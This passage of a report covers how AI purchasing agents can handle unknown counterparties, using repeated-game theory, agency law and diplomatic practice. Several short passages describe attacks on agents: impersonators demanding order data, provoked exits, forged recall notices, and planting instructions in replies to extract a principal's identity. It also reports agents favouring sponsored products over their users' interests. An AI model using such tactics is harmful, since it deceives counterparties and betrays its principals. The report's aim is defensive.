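At these payoffs, the sum of the powers of δ, one for each opening defection, must be at least 1. One opening defection is therefore not enough when δ is below 1. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives the formula for two, which requires a δ of about 0.618 or more. Longer openings lower the requirement towards 1/2, the same as for a grim player whose partner can't leave.

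This assumes that a partner never disappears by accident. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's game, each player survives a round with probability δ, so the partnership survives with probability δ². A player that cheats then loses less, because it might soon have lost its partner anyway. Two opening defections are still enough at δ = 0.9, but the minimum δ for this rises from 0.618 to about 0.79.

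They also found that openings can be shorter if players don't all use the same one. In one of their numerical examples, a single opening defection is not quite enough if everyone uses it, but a mixture is stable in which some players begin cooperating after one round and others after two. A player that starts again may meet one of the slower partners, who will exploit it in the second round, and that risk makes up for the shorter opening. The average payoff is higher than if everybody waited two rounds.

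Russell and colleagues asked which plan a population would reach if its members copied whoever was doing better. When plans have seven moves, with the last one repeated forever, 17 of the 128 possible plans are stable. One is constant defection, and the other 16 all begin with at least two defections and end in cooperation. In simulations from 100,000 random starting mixtures, the plans that won most often had longer openings than they needed. The best plan cooperates early, so it loses to every plan that defects on a move where it cooperates. Real markets of agents could plausibly get stuck in the same way, with agents warier of newcomers than they need to be. A marketplace operator might help by publishing a standard opening for everyone to use.

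These plans also treat the players alike, although a buyer and a seller have different things to gain. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extends the theory to unequal players. It proves that finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff is computationally hard in general, but gives a workable method for cases where the plan maximises the two sides' combined payoff.

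### Beginning with small deals

Mutual defection is a crude way to make starting a new partnership unattractive, because the partners give up everything they could have gained. They can instead trade on a small scale from the beginning.

Suppose the first two deals are 40% of the normal size, so that gains and losses relative to mutual defection are 40% as large. Mutual cooperation then yields 1.8 instead of 3, while a cheat gets 2.6 and its victim 0.6. A new partnership is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 24.3, or about 27.7, compared with 26.2 when both sides defect twice. Cheating on a full-sized deal and restarting yields 5 + 0.9 × 27.7, just under the 30 from continuing to cooperate, so cooperation still holds. Cheating on one of the small deals is also worse than cooperating.

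No opening can do much better than this. If V is the value of a new partnership, cheating is unattractive only when 5 + 0.9V ≤ 30, so V can't exceed about 27.8. However gently the partners begin, a new partnership must be worth at least about 2.2 points less to each of them than an established one, or they would gain by cheating and starting again with someone else.

Berker and Conitzer give an example with a middle level of cooperation. Mutual defection gives each player 4, partial cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8, and a player that defects on a full cooperator gains an extra 6. When δ is close to 1, a cheat loses only 4 from one opening round of mutual defection, which is too little to deter it, and 8 from two. With one round of defection followed by one of partial cooperation, it loses 7, which is enough to deter it and wastes less than two rounds of defection.

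Economists call this "starting small". Ghosh and Ray analysed it in 1996 for communities where news of bad behaviour doesn't spread, and Joel Watson later studied partners who raise the stakes gradually because neither is sure of the other's motives. With strangers, small deals also expose impatient cheats while little is at stake, though they don't expose patient ones.

Also, no opening can deter a big enough theft, such as that of the order data. At δ = 0.9, a cheat loses only 18 points even if the poor rounds never end, so it gains by cheating whenever T is above 21.

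### Who is looking for a partner

*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) does not rely on initial defections. In its model, each player either always cooperates or always defects, and decides only when to leave. The key strategy is to cooperate and leave only if the partner defects.

Cheats keep losing their partners, so they are over-represented in the pool of players looking for one. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an average life of 20 rounds, the model's formulas imply that cheats make up about 9% of the population but 39% of the pool. A cheat is therefore punished by often meeting another cheat when it returns to the pool. Cooperation can begin in the first round in this model because the cheats never quite die out. If they did, the pool would be full of trusting partners and cheating would again be advantageous.

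Leaving sustains cooperation only if players live long enough. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 players, with one newcomer in 20 picking its strategy at random. Cooperation almost vanished when lives averaged 5 rounds and became dominant from every starting point they tried when lives averaged 50. In between, the population could settle into either state. At the payoffs used in this report, the formulas require an average life of at least 11 rounds, so at δ = 0.9 leaving would not sustain cooperation by itself, but two opening defections would.

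An honest firm that drops a supplier has to look for a new partner in the same pool as the cheats. On these figures, its next partner has a 39% chance of being a cheat, even though the market as a whole is 91% honest. A purchasing agent that judges its prospects by the firms it already deals with will drop suppliers too readily.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, tested whether exit helps or harms cooperation overall by simulating populations that could evolve almost any strategy, with and without the option to leave. With exit, cooperating from the first round was never stable, but average cooperation was 42% higher. The exact figure depends on the range of payoffs they chose, but exit did not lower cooperation at any setting. Exit helped partly because cooperators stayed together and left defectors to play each other, and partly because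 populations in which everyone defected recovered sooner.

When cheats are rare, a victim that leaves frees the cheat to exploit somebody else. Staying and defecting forever would keep the cheat occupied and gaining nothing more, but the victim still does better by leaving. In Graser and colleagues' comparison, staying to punish was better only when cheats were so common that cooperation was already collapsing.

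Refusing to play at all is much less useful than leaving because of what a partner did. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) found that when strangers from a large, mixed population meet for a single round and can opt out, the only stable result is that everybody opts out. By contrast, *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) found almost full cooperation when players met repeatedly and could decide whether to opt out based on past behaviour.

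### Language models that can leave

There is little evidence on how language models use the option to leave an interaction. Gao and Raffo compared fixed and changing partners, but the researchers assigned the partners. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let agents end a match after any round and move on. Each agent had too few rounds to play every match to its full length, so it had a reason to be selective about which ones to continue.

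Tonini and Galke used three small open models, with six copies of one model in each tournament. When agents played only for themselves, Qwen3 cooperated with an unknown opponent in 27% of first rounds, Phi4 in 29% and Cogito in 61%. When they also belonged to competing teams, Qwen3's rate rose to 39% and Phi4's to 43%, although in the first round an agent couldn't tell which team its opponent was on. Tonini and Galke don't report how often agents left or what happened before they did, and they ran no version without the option to leave, so we can't tell whether that option contributed to the low cooperation rates.

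There is slightly more evidence about exclusion by a group. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), groups of language-model agents could contribute to a common fund. Their contributions rose over time when they could gossip about one another. Letting them expel members as well made no significant difference, whereas people in the same kind of experiment contributed most when they faced expulsion. Gossip may have had this effect because the agents acted to protect their reputations, or because their training data describes people doing so.

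Developers have written little about when a model should end an exchange with another agent. The clearest rule covers chats with people. Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to end chats in Anthropic's consumer products in extreme cases of persistent abuse, according to the company's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as an easy precaution in case the models have welfare that such chats could harm. It describes ending a chat as a "last resort" after several attempts at redirection have failed, according to TechBriefly's *Claude AI gains ability to end harmful chats* (2025). The model is not supposed to leave a user who shows signs of self-harm or crisis. After a chat ends, the user can start a new one at once, according to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*.

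Some of this would suit a purchasing agent. Trying to redirect the other side first protects honest strangers who have made a mistake, and letting them return limits the harm of a wrong decision. But a manufacturer will have to write its own rule, because a hostile agent can keep trying however often it is redirected, and a single request for the order data may justify ending the conversation.

### When to stop

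Suppose an established supplier has sent a short order and hasn't explained why. The purchasing agent can leave and start again elsewhere, which is worth 26.2 in the example with two opening defections. It could also give the supplier one more round. If the shortage was an accident, cooperation resumes and is worth 30. If the supplier has turned into a permanent cheat, the agent gets 0 in the next round and then leaves, for a total of 0.9 × 26.2 = 23.6. Let a be the chance that it was an accident. Staying is better when

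30a + 23.6(1 − a) ≥ 26.2,

so the agent should stay if it is more than about 41% sure that the supplier is honest. If one more betrayal would cost 50, it needs to be about 93% sure.

These thresholds assume that the next supplier will be honest. If many suppliers in the pool cheat, starting again with a new one is worth less, so the agent should be more patient. Where it can, it should make the next order smaller instead of leaving.

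An agent can stop much sooner with a stranger, because there is usually no relationship to save. It has good reason to stop if the stranger repeats a request the agent has refused, contradicts its own account of whom it serves, or takes more work than the deal could be worth. Refusing once did not protect most agents in the simulated New York, so an agent that has already decided should end the conversation rather than give the stranger more chances to persuade it.

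### What to finish and what to say

Leaving can be a way of cheating. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models players who decide whether to commit to a deal and then whether to cooperate, defect or leave. The option to leave made players much more willing to commit, but many then left. When the rules rewarded commitment and tolerated leaving, some players committed only to collect the reward. A strict rule against leaving produced more cooperation, but a tolerant one sometimes made everyone better off because some games are better abandoned.

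For the purchasing agent, this means settling what it already owes. It should pay for boxes that have arrived, release the loading bay if it won't be using it, and say whether the manufacturer will still accept an order in transit. It should also cancel any access it has given the other side. If it suspects the other side of fraud, a person should decide whether to pay the debt, since the money may be going to the wrong account.

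The agent should normally say that it is stopping. If it goes silent, an honest supplier may assume its message got lost and resend it several times, or keep a lorry reserved for an order that isn't coming. A clear ending also makes leaving a better deterrent, because a supplier that doesn't know why it lost a customer has no reason to treat the next one differently.

When an agent refuses to continue, it can state the rule it is applying and share the evidence only with its principal, because a fraudster could use the evidence. "We don't share order data with senders we can't verify" helps an honest firm but gives a fraudster nothing useful. If the agent wrote "Your domain is nine days old and your invoice number is in the wrong format", a fraudster would learn what to fix. The agent should also give the address of a person at the manufacturer who can reverse the decision, and then not reply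 to further argument.

An agent that ends a conversation should always tell its principal, though a line in a daily summary is enough for most strangers. The manufacturer still needs boxes after its agent stops negotiating with a supplier. If the agent doesn't report these exits, nobody will notice that it has been ending difficult negotiations it should have finished.

Deciding whether to warn other firms is harder. If the purchasing agent says nothing, the cheat can go on to defraud others, and the experiment with gossip suggests that gossip can keep agents honest. But false accusations can also spread, as one did in Microsoft's test. The purchasing agent would do better to report the incident to the marketplace's operator or the supplier's published security contact, with the messages attached, and leave public accusations to people.

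Passing on good reports about a partner is safer than passing on bad ones. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other reference letters when they part. Nobody can check the letters' contents, but having one shortens the opening period with the next partner. Where agents can easily create false names, a firm that the reader already knows would need to sign the letter.

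### Exits that an attacker provokes

Enemies can exploit an agent that leaves easily. A rival that wants to stop the factory's supply of boxes can send abuse or crude demands for data under the supplier's name until the purchasing agent cuts the supplier off. It can also do the same to the supplier's agent under the manufacturer's name. Neither approach requires breaking into anything.

Russell and colleagues' model can be used to estimate the damage, because it lets partnerships break up at random even when both sides have behaved well. With two opening defections and δ = 0.9, a 10% chance of a breakup in each round lowers the value of a new partnership from 26.2 to 23.1. Once the chance passes about 31%, honest players do better by cheating, because the relationship will probably end soon whatever they do. An attacker that can provoke enough breakups can therefore lead honest partners to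 cheat without taking part in any of their deals.

The purchasing agent can reduce this risk by cutting off only as much contact as the evidence justifies. If an unverified address sends abuse in the supplier's name, the agent should stop answering that address and keep dealing with the supplier through the channel it has on file. Even a message with a valid signature may come from a hijacked agent, so it justifies suspending automatic dealings and telephoning the supplier, but not cancelling the contract. The software around the agent can enforce this limit by letting it end any conversation on its own but requiring a person's approval to drop an established supplier.

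The delay lets some real cheats stay on the supplier list for a day or two, but they can do little while orders and payments are on hold. An honest supplier whose name someone else has misused will lose a day of automatic orders but keep the customer.

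## Rules from agency law and diplomacy

When an impostor misuses a supplier's name, either the supplier or its customer bears the loss. Courts settled disputes like this long before computers existed, because merchants have always sent people to trade for them in places where nobody knew them. Governments have had a harder version of the problem, since they sometimes have to receive envoys from rulers who may be about to attack. Many of the rules lawyers and diplomats worked out don't require anyone to judge whether the stranger is honest.

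### Named, unnamed and hidden principals

US agency law comes mostly from state court decisions. Many judges rely on a summary of it, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). In this law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else and under that person's control.

Suppose a manufacturer authorizes a human buyer to order boxes for it, the buyer orders $2,000 worth, and the manufacturer doesn't pay. Whom the seller can sue depends on what the seller knew when it took the order.

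| Principal | What the seller knew | Who owes the $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The buyer was acting for the manufacturer | The manufacturer, and usually not the buyer |
| Unidentified | The buyer was acting for somebody, but not for whom | The manufacturer, and usually the buyer too |
| Undisclosed | Nothing, so the buyer seemed to be acting alone | The manufacturer and the buyer |

These rules are defaults, and the parties can agree otherwise (Open Casebook, *Undisclosed Principal*, 2025). Desai and Riedl explain the reasoning in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). A seller that doesn't know the principal's name can't check the principal's credit, so it must have been relying at least partly on the buyer. The buyer can also supply the name most easily, and has a good reason to, because doing so normally frees the buyer from the debt.

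The seller can deal with the buyer without trusting the unknown principal, because the buyer is personally liable for the order. An honest buyer can still keep the manufacturer's name private, perhaps to stop the price from going up.

A buyer who claims to act for someone else without authority is liable for making that claim. Chest of Books' *A Liability Of Agent In Contract* gives the example of a man who tells a farmer that somebody has sent him to buy cattle. The farmer hands them over, and they die on the road. If the man had authority, the farmer can seek payment from the principal. If he had none, he must compensate the farmer for his loss, even if he honestly believed that he was authorised. The farmer cannot get this compensation if he knew the facts as well as the man did.

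### Apparent authority and when to ask

A principal can also be bound by a deal it never authorised if its agent had apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent with the title of vice president of operations, a matching email signature and a purchase order that carries the same name and title. A seller can normally rely on these, because the principal is responsible for managing such appearances.

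The requirement that the belief trace back to the principal is the useful part for anyone dealing with strangers. "I act for your supplier" creates no apparent authority, however convincingly the stranger writes it, because the supplier had no part in it. If the supplier lists the agent on its own website, it has helped to create the belief. (Signed digital credentials do the same job.)

An agent's apparent authority can outlast its real authority. If the supplier withdraws its sales agent's permission on Monday and tells nobody, a customer that has dealt with that agent for a year may be able to hold the supplier to a deal the agent made on Tuesday. A supplier may even be liable for an impostor's deals if it knows that customers believe the impostor and takes no reasonable steps to warn them.

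The law doesn't require customers to confirm every agent's authority with its principal. Singapore Law Watch explains that such a requirement would make ordinary trade slow and expensive. Suppose a supplier's sales agent makes 1,000 offers a year, and one exceeds the agent's authority and costs somebody $2,000. If customers spent $10 checking each offer, they would spend $10,000 to avoid a $2,000 loss. The supplier might prevent the same loss by spending $500 on a price limit in its software, so it makes sense to hold the supplier responsible and let customers rely on ordinary offers.

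By contrast, a $10 check is worth paying for when an offer is unusual. If one in 20 offers of 60% off turns out to be unauthorised, the expected loss from accepting one unchecked is $100. A customer that skips the check will also struggle to convince a court that its belief was reasonable. It will have the same difficulty if its purchasing agent has read that the sales agent may offer at most 10% off, because the purchasing agent can't then reasonably believe that a 15% discount is authorised.

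### When nobody can sue the agent

The rule about unidentified principals works because a human buyer has money to lose. A program has no money and isn't a legal person, so if it orders boxes for an unnamed principal and nobody pays, the seller can't recover the money from it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua et al., 2026) adds that a program has no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it.

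Apparent authority carries over much better, since it depends on the principal's conduct and the principal is still a firm with assets. A firm should expect to be liable for promises its software makes to the public, and courts may not even need the doctrine to hold it liable. In a 2024 case that Desai and Riedl discuss, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares.

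It can also be hard to say who the principal is. Cheong and colleagues point out that the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user all shape what the agent does. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys it at $450 because the platform has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. This seems to happen in practice, since Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A stranger's agent can therefore name its user truthfully and still be serving someone else.

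Desai and Riedl are not very worried about these problems. They would use agency law to identify harms, then prevent those harms with engineering instead of lawsuits. For example, a shop's ordering system can reject any order that lacks a named buyer or a working means of payment. A human agent can ignore a duty to disclose the principal, but the ordering system can enforce disclosure because a program can't complete the purchase without the shop's cooperation.

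This is convincing for purchases at a checkout, but less so for the stranger that asks the purchasing agent for a year of order data, because that request doesn't go through a payment system. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent can negotiate and make promises before anyone authenticates it, and that its principal can tell it to withhold the principal's name or lie about it. They mention bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no way to find out whom to charge. They propose that developers train models to treat disclosure as part of honesty, and warn that courts might otherwise hold developers liable.

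A deposit can protect against somebody who builds a dishonest agent on purpose, which training won't do. It replaces the money that a human agent would have had at risk. Suppose an agent for an unnamed firm orders custom-printed boxes that would cost $600 to make and be worthless to anyone else. With $600 held in advance, the seller is at least as safe as it would be with a solvent human buyer. An honest firm can still keep its name private, though it has to tie up $600 to do so.

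### How states receive an ambassador

Almost every state has joined the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which sets out what amounts to a procedure for dealing with another government's agent:

1. Two states open relations only if both agree. The sending state then proposes a particular ambassador, and the host can refuse that person without giving a reason.
2. The ambassador presents credentials, or supplies a true copy to the host's foreign ministry. Official business then goes through that ministry or another that the two states have agreed on.
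3. The host may not arrest the ambassador, enter the embassy without consent, seize its papers or open its diplomatic bag. The ambassador still has a duty to obey local law, and courts at home keep their jurisdiction.
4. The host can declare any diplomat unwelcome at any time, again without explanation. The sending state must recall the diplomat or end the posting, and if it doesn't, the host can stop recognising the person as a diplomat. Even in wartime, the host has to help foreign diplomats leave.
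5. A state that applies a rule narrowly to foreign diplomats can expect the same treatment for its own.

The host doesn't have to decide that the ambassador is trustworthy, because it controls who comes in and can end the visit at any time. In return, it gives up the power to search or arrest the ambassador during the visit. Giving up that power carries real risk. Before 1961, a host that suspected a diplomatic bag could challenge the courier, and the sending state then had to take the bag back or allow an inspection. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009), says the drafters dropped this rule after long argument, because secure messages are probably the protection that embassies need most. In 1984 somebody fired from the Libyan mission in London and killed a policewoman. Britain broke off relations, and everyone inside left under immunity.

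States mostly keep these rules anyway. According to Denza, this is because every state both sends and receives diplomats, so its own people abroad are "in a sense hostages" to its good behaviour. This incentive doesn't always protect diplomats. Iran's new revolutionary government allowed captors to hold US embassy staff in Tehran for more than a year. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran, and Denza thinks the judgment helped the United States keep international support until Algeria brokered the hostages' release.

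The purchasing agent can copy the diplomatic rules on admission, fixed channels and expulsion. It can accept new contacts only at one address, require them to say whom they act for, and stop dealing with any of them. But expulsion without reasons is harsher in business. A government can replace an expelled ambassador, while a small supplier may have only one agent, so the supplier still needs a stated rule and a way to appeal.

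Diplomatic inviolability has a narrower equivalent for agents. An agent that suspects a stranger shouldn't plant instructions in its reply to make the stranger reveal its principal. The stranger may be an honest firm's agent that has made a mistake, and if agents routinely attacked each other this way, honest ones would have to treat every reply as dangerous.

### Talking to an enemy under a white flag

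An ambassador usually comes from a state at peace with the host, but a commander in war knows that an envoy's principal is hostile. The *Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), part of the Hague Conventions, protect an envoy whom one side has authorised to talk to the other and who comes forward with a white flag. They also protect an accompanying flag-bearer, interpreter, and trumpeter, bugler or drummer.

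Under articles 32 to 34, the commander doesn't always have to receive the envoy. If he does, he can take any steps necessary to stop the envoy from gathering information, such as blindfolding him. If the envoy abuses the visit, the commander can detain him temporarily. The envoy loses protection altogether only on clear and incontestable proof that he used his position to commit or provoke treason. Heavier responses require stronger evidence, which makes sense because few envoys would come forward if they could be shot on suspicion.

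A commander can hear what an enemy has to say without trusting him. A purchasing agent can do the same by passing a suspicious sender to a separate program that can't see the order data, spend money or write to anyone else. That program can safely discuss an offer because it has nothing to leak. This slows down an honest sender but otherwise does them little harm.

The same regulations distinguish violations by a government from violations by individuals. If one side seriously violates an armistice, the other can denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. If private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured side can only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer whose supplier's agent has been hijacked can ask the supplier for compensation, but can cancel the contract only if the supplier was behind the fraud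 or refuses to act.

A white flag does not physically protect the person carrying it. In 1995 the mayor of the besieged Bosnian town of Zepa carried one to negotiate a surrender with General Ratko Mladic, and Crimes of War reports that Serb forces seized and imprisoned the mayor and three companions.

### Why a false truce is worse than a decoy

Soldiers may lawfully deceive the enemy in many ways. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permissible. But soldiers may not wave a white flag to lure the enemy into the open and then shoot. This is perfidy, which Price (2020) defines as falsely claiming the protection of the laws of war to gain a military advantage. Examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) include feigned surrender, feigned wounds and misuse of the red cross emblem.

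The difference lies in what the other side learns from the trick. An army that has wasted shells on dummy tanks will look more closely at tanks, which harms nobody else, but an army that has lost men to a false surrender will hesitate to accept a real one. According to a US Army course text, *Treachery and Perfidy*, soldiers stop respecting protected status once they suspect the enemy of abusing it. Watts (2014) raises the same concern in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, because even one betrayal can end humanitarian exchanges between the two sides.

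The trust threshold implies that even a small share of false white flags can make it unwise to honour any. Suppose a commander gains 1 by honouring a genuine flag and loses 9 by walking into a trap. If more than one flag in ten is false, he does better to ignore them all, and honest parties lose the ability to surrender or negotiate.

The criminal ban is narrower than this reasoning suggests. Price notes that the crime covers only perfidy that kills or injures. The wider prohibition that the ICRC describes also covers capture, but states would not agree to outlaw all perfidy. Watts argues that the narrow wording makes prosecution easier but loses much of the ban's original purpose, which was to let enemies keep trusting certain messages.

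Between commercial agents, the equivalent of a decoy might be feigning indifference to a deal the agent badly wants. Anthropic's rule that Claude should basically never lie is stricter than the laws of war, since it would rule out most misinformation. The equivalent of a false white flag is a fake safety recall, fraud alert or audit, like the one Microsoft Research used against its agents. People want their agents to respond quickly to such messages. If most recall notices are tricks, agents will learn to ignore them, and the next factory with contaminated packaging will have trouble warning its customers. A marketplace therefore has good reason to punish a forged recall notice much more severely than a bluff about price.

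### Osgood's announced concessions

These rules keep a channel open between enemies but don't reduce their hostility. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce tension without first trusting each other, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side announces a concession and carries it out without waiting for a bargain. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the other side that something has changed. If the other side responds in kind, the next step can be bigger, and if it doesn't, the first side can take the concession back.

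Tit-for-tat offers no such way out once both sides are defecting. Suppose the manufacturer and an old supplier are stuck in mutual defection, each earning 1 per round at the usual payoffs. If the purchasing agent cooperates once while the supplier still defects, it gets 0 instead of 1. If that persuades the supplier to cooperate from then on, the agent gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 18 at δ = 0.9. One concession is therefore worth trying if its chance of success is above 1/18, or about 6%. If the supplier cooperates only after three concessions in a row, the agent loses 2.71 in total and the later gains are worth 14.58, so the chance of success has to be above about 19%.

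Osgood's insistence on small steps also follows from these numbers. If a concession would let the supplier inflict a loss of 50, the agent could lose 51 by making it, far more than the 18 it could gain. The agent might announce that it will pay the next $200 invoice on the day of delivery, then do the same for larger invoices if the boxes arrive in full. It should not hand over the order data as a gesture of goodwill.

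The best-known case is President Kennedy's halt to nuclear testing in 1963. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and the Belfer Center credits the exchange with leading directly to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But the two governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before and may have been ready for an agreement anyway. This one success is therefore weak evidence of how often the method works.

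Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, compared the plan with alternatives in the laboratory. They reduced it to a program that made a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against this program or one of three others. One alternative played tit-for-tat. Another used its announcements to deceive, which is a useful comparison because a real enemy can announce concessions too.

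In another experiment, 96 people each played three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated opponent. In the first block, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the second, it either kept doing so or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. In the third, it always cooperated. The results supported the prediction that people would cooperate more after the conciliatory strategy, even when they moved second and could safely exploit each concession.

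That result is encouraging, but the conciliatory opponent differed from the other in both words and conduct, so the comparison can't show how much the announcements contributed. The players also couldn't leave and come back under another name, whereas a fraudster could do this to collect the first concession again. Osgood's plan therefore suits a feud with a known supplier much better than a first meeting with a stranger.

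### Without a return address

Ambassadors come from fewer than 200 states, which can all identify one another and mostly expect to exist for a long time. If an envoy plants a listening device, the host knows which government to blame. A stranger's agent may come from any of millions of firms, or from a person posing as a firm, and the name it uses may disappear within hours.

Let r be the chance that a victim can trace misconduct to a principal that can still be punished. Retaliation deters misconduct only if r times the principal's potential loss is at least as large as its gain. A government that would gain 10 from an abuse but lose 100 in diplomatic access if caught will behave even if r is only 10%. If a theft is worth more than the thief's future business, the threat of losing that business won't deter the thief even if r is 100%.

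Reciprocity protects diplomats less when r falls or the other side has nothing to lose. Denza observes that public concern has shifted from diplomats who abuse their immunity to terrorists who attack them. A group with no embassies has no diplomats who could face reprisals. Kidnappings of diplomats were a serious problem in the 1970s, and governments brought them somewhat under control by collectively refusing to give in to blackmail rather than through reciprocity.

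The rules that one side can apply alone survive best among unknown agents, as the table shows.

| Rule | What it relies on | Use with an unknown AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or expel without proof of wrongdoing | Control over one's own door | Works, though the sender can return under a new name |
| Listen to an enemy under guard | Control over what the envoy can see | Works fully |
| Believe in authority only if it traces to the principal | A principal that exists and can be sued | Works if the principal is a real firm |
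| Hold the agent liable for an unnamed principal | An agent with money | Needs a deposit or payment in advance |
| Protect the envoy from harm | Each side's fear for its own envoys | Works as self-restraint, but the other side may not return it |
| Ban false claims to protection | A shared need for trusted messages | Weak unless somebody can punish offenders |
| Make announced concessions | An opponent that stays and remembers | Suits known partners, not strangers |

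A marketplace can restore some of the missing conditions by admitting firms instead of individual agents. It can check each firm's legal identity once, as a foreign ministry checks an ambassador's credentials, and hold a deposit to compensate victims if one of the firm's agents cheats. Members can then deal with an agent they have never met because they know where to complain. A new firm has to wait for admission and pay the deposit before it can sell anything, so the marketplace should keep the wait and the deposit in proportion to what a new member could steal.
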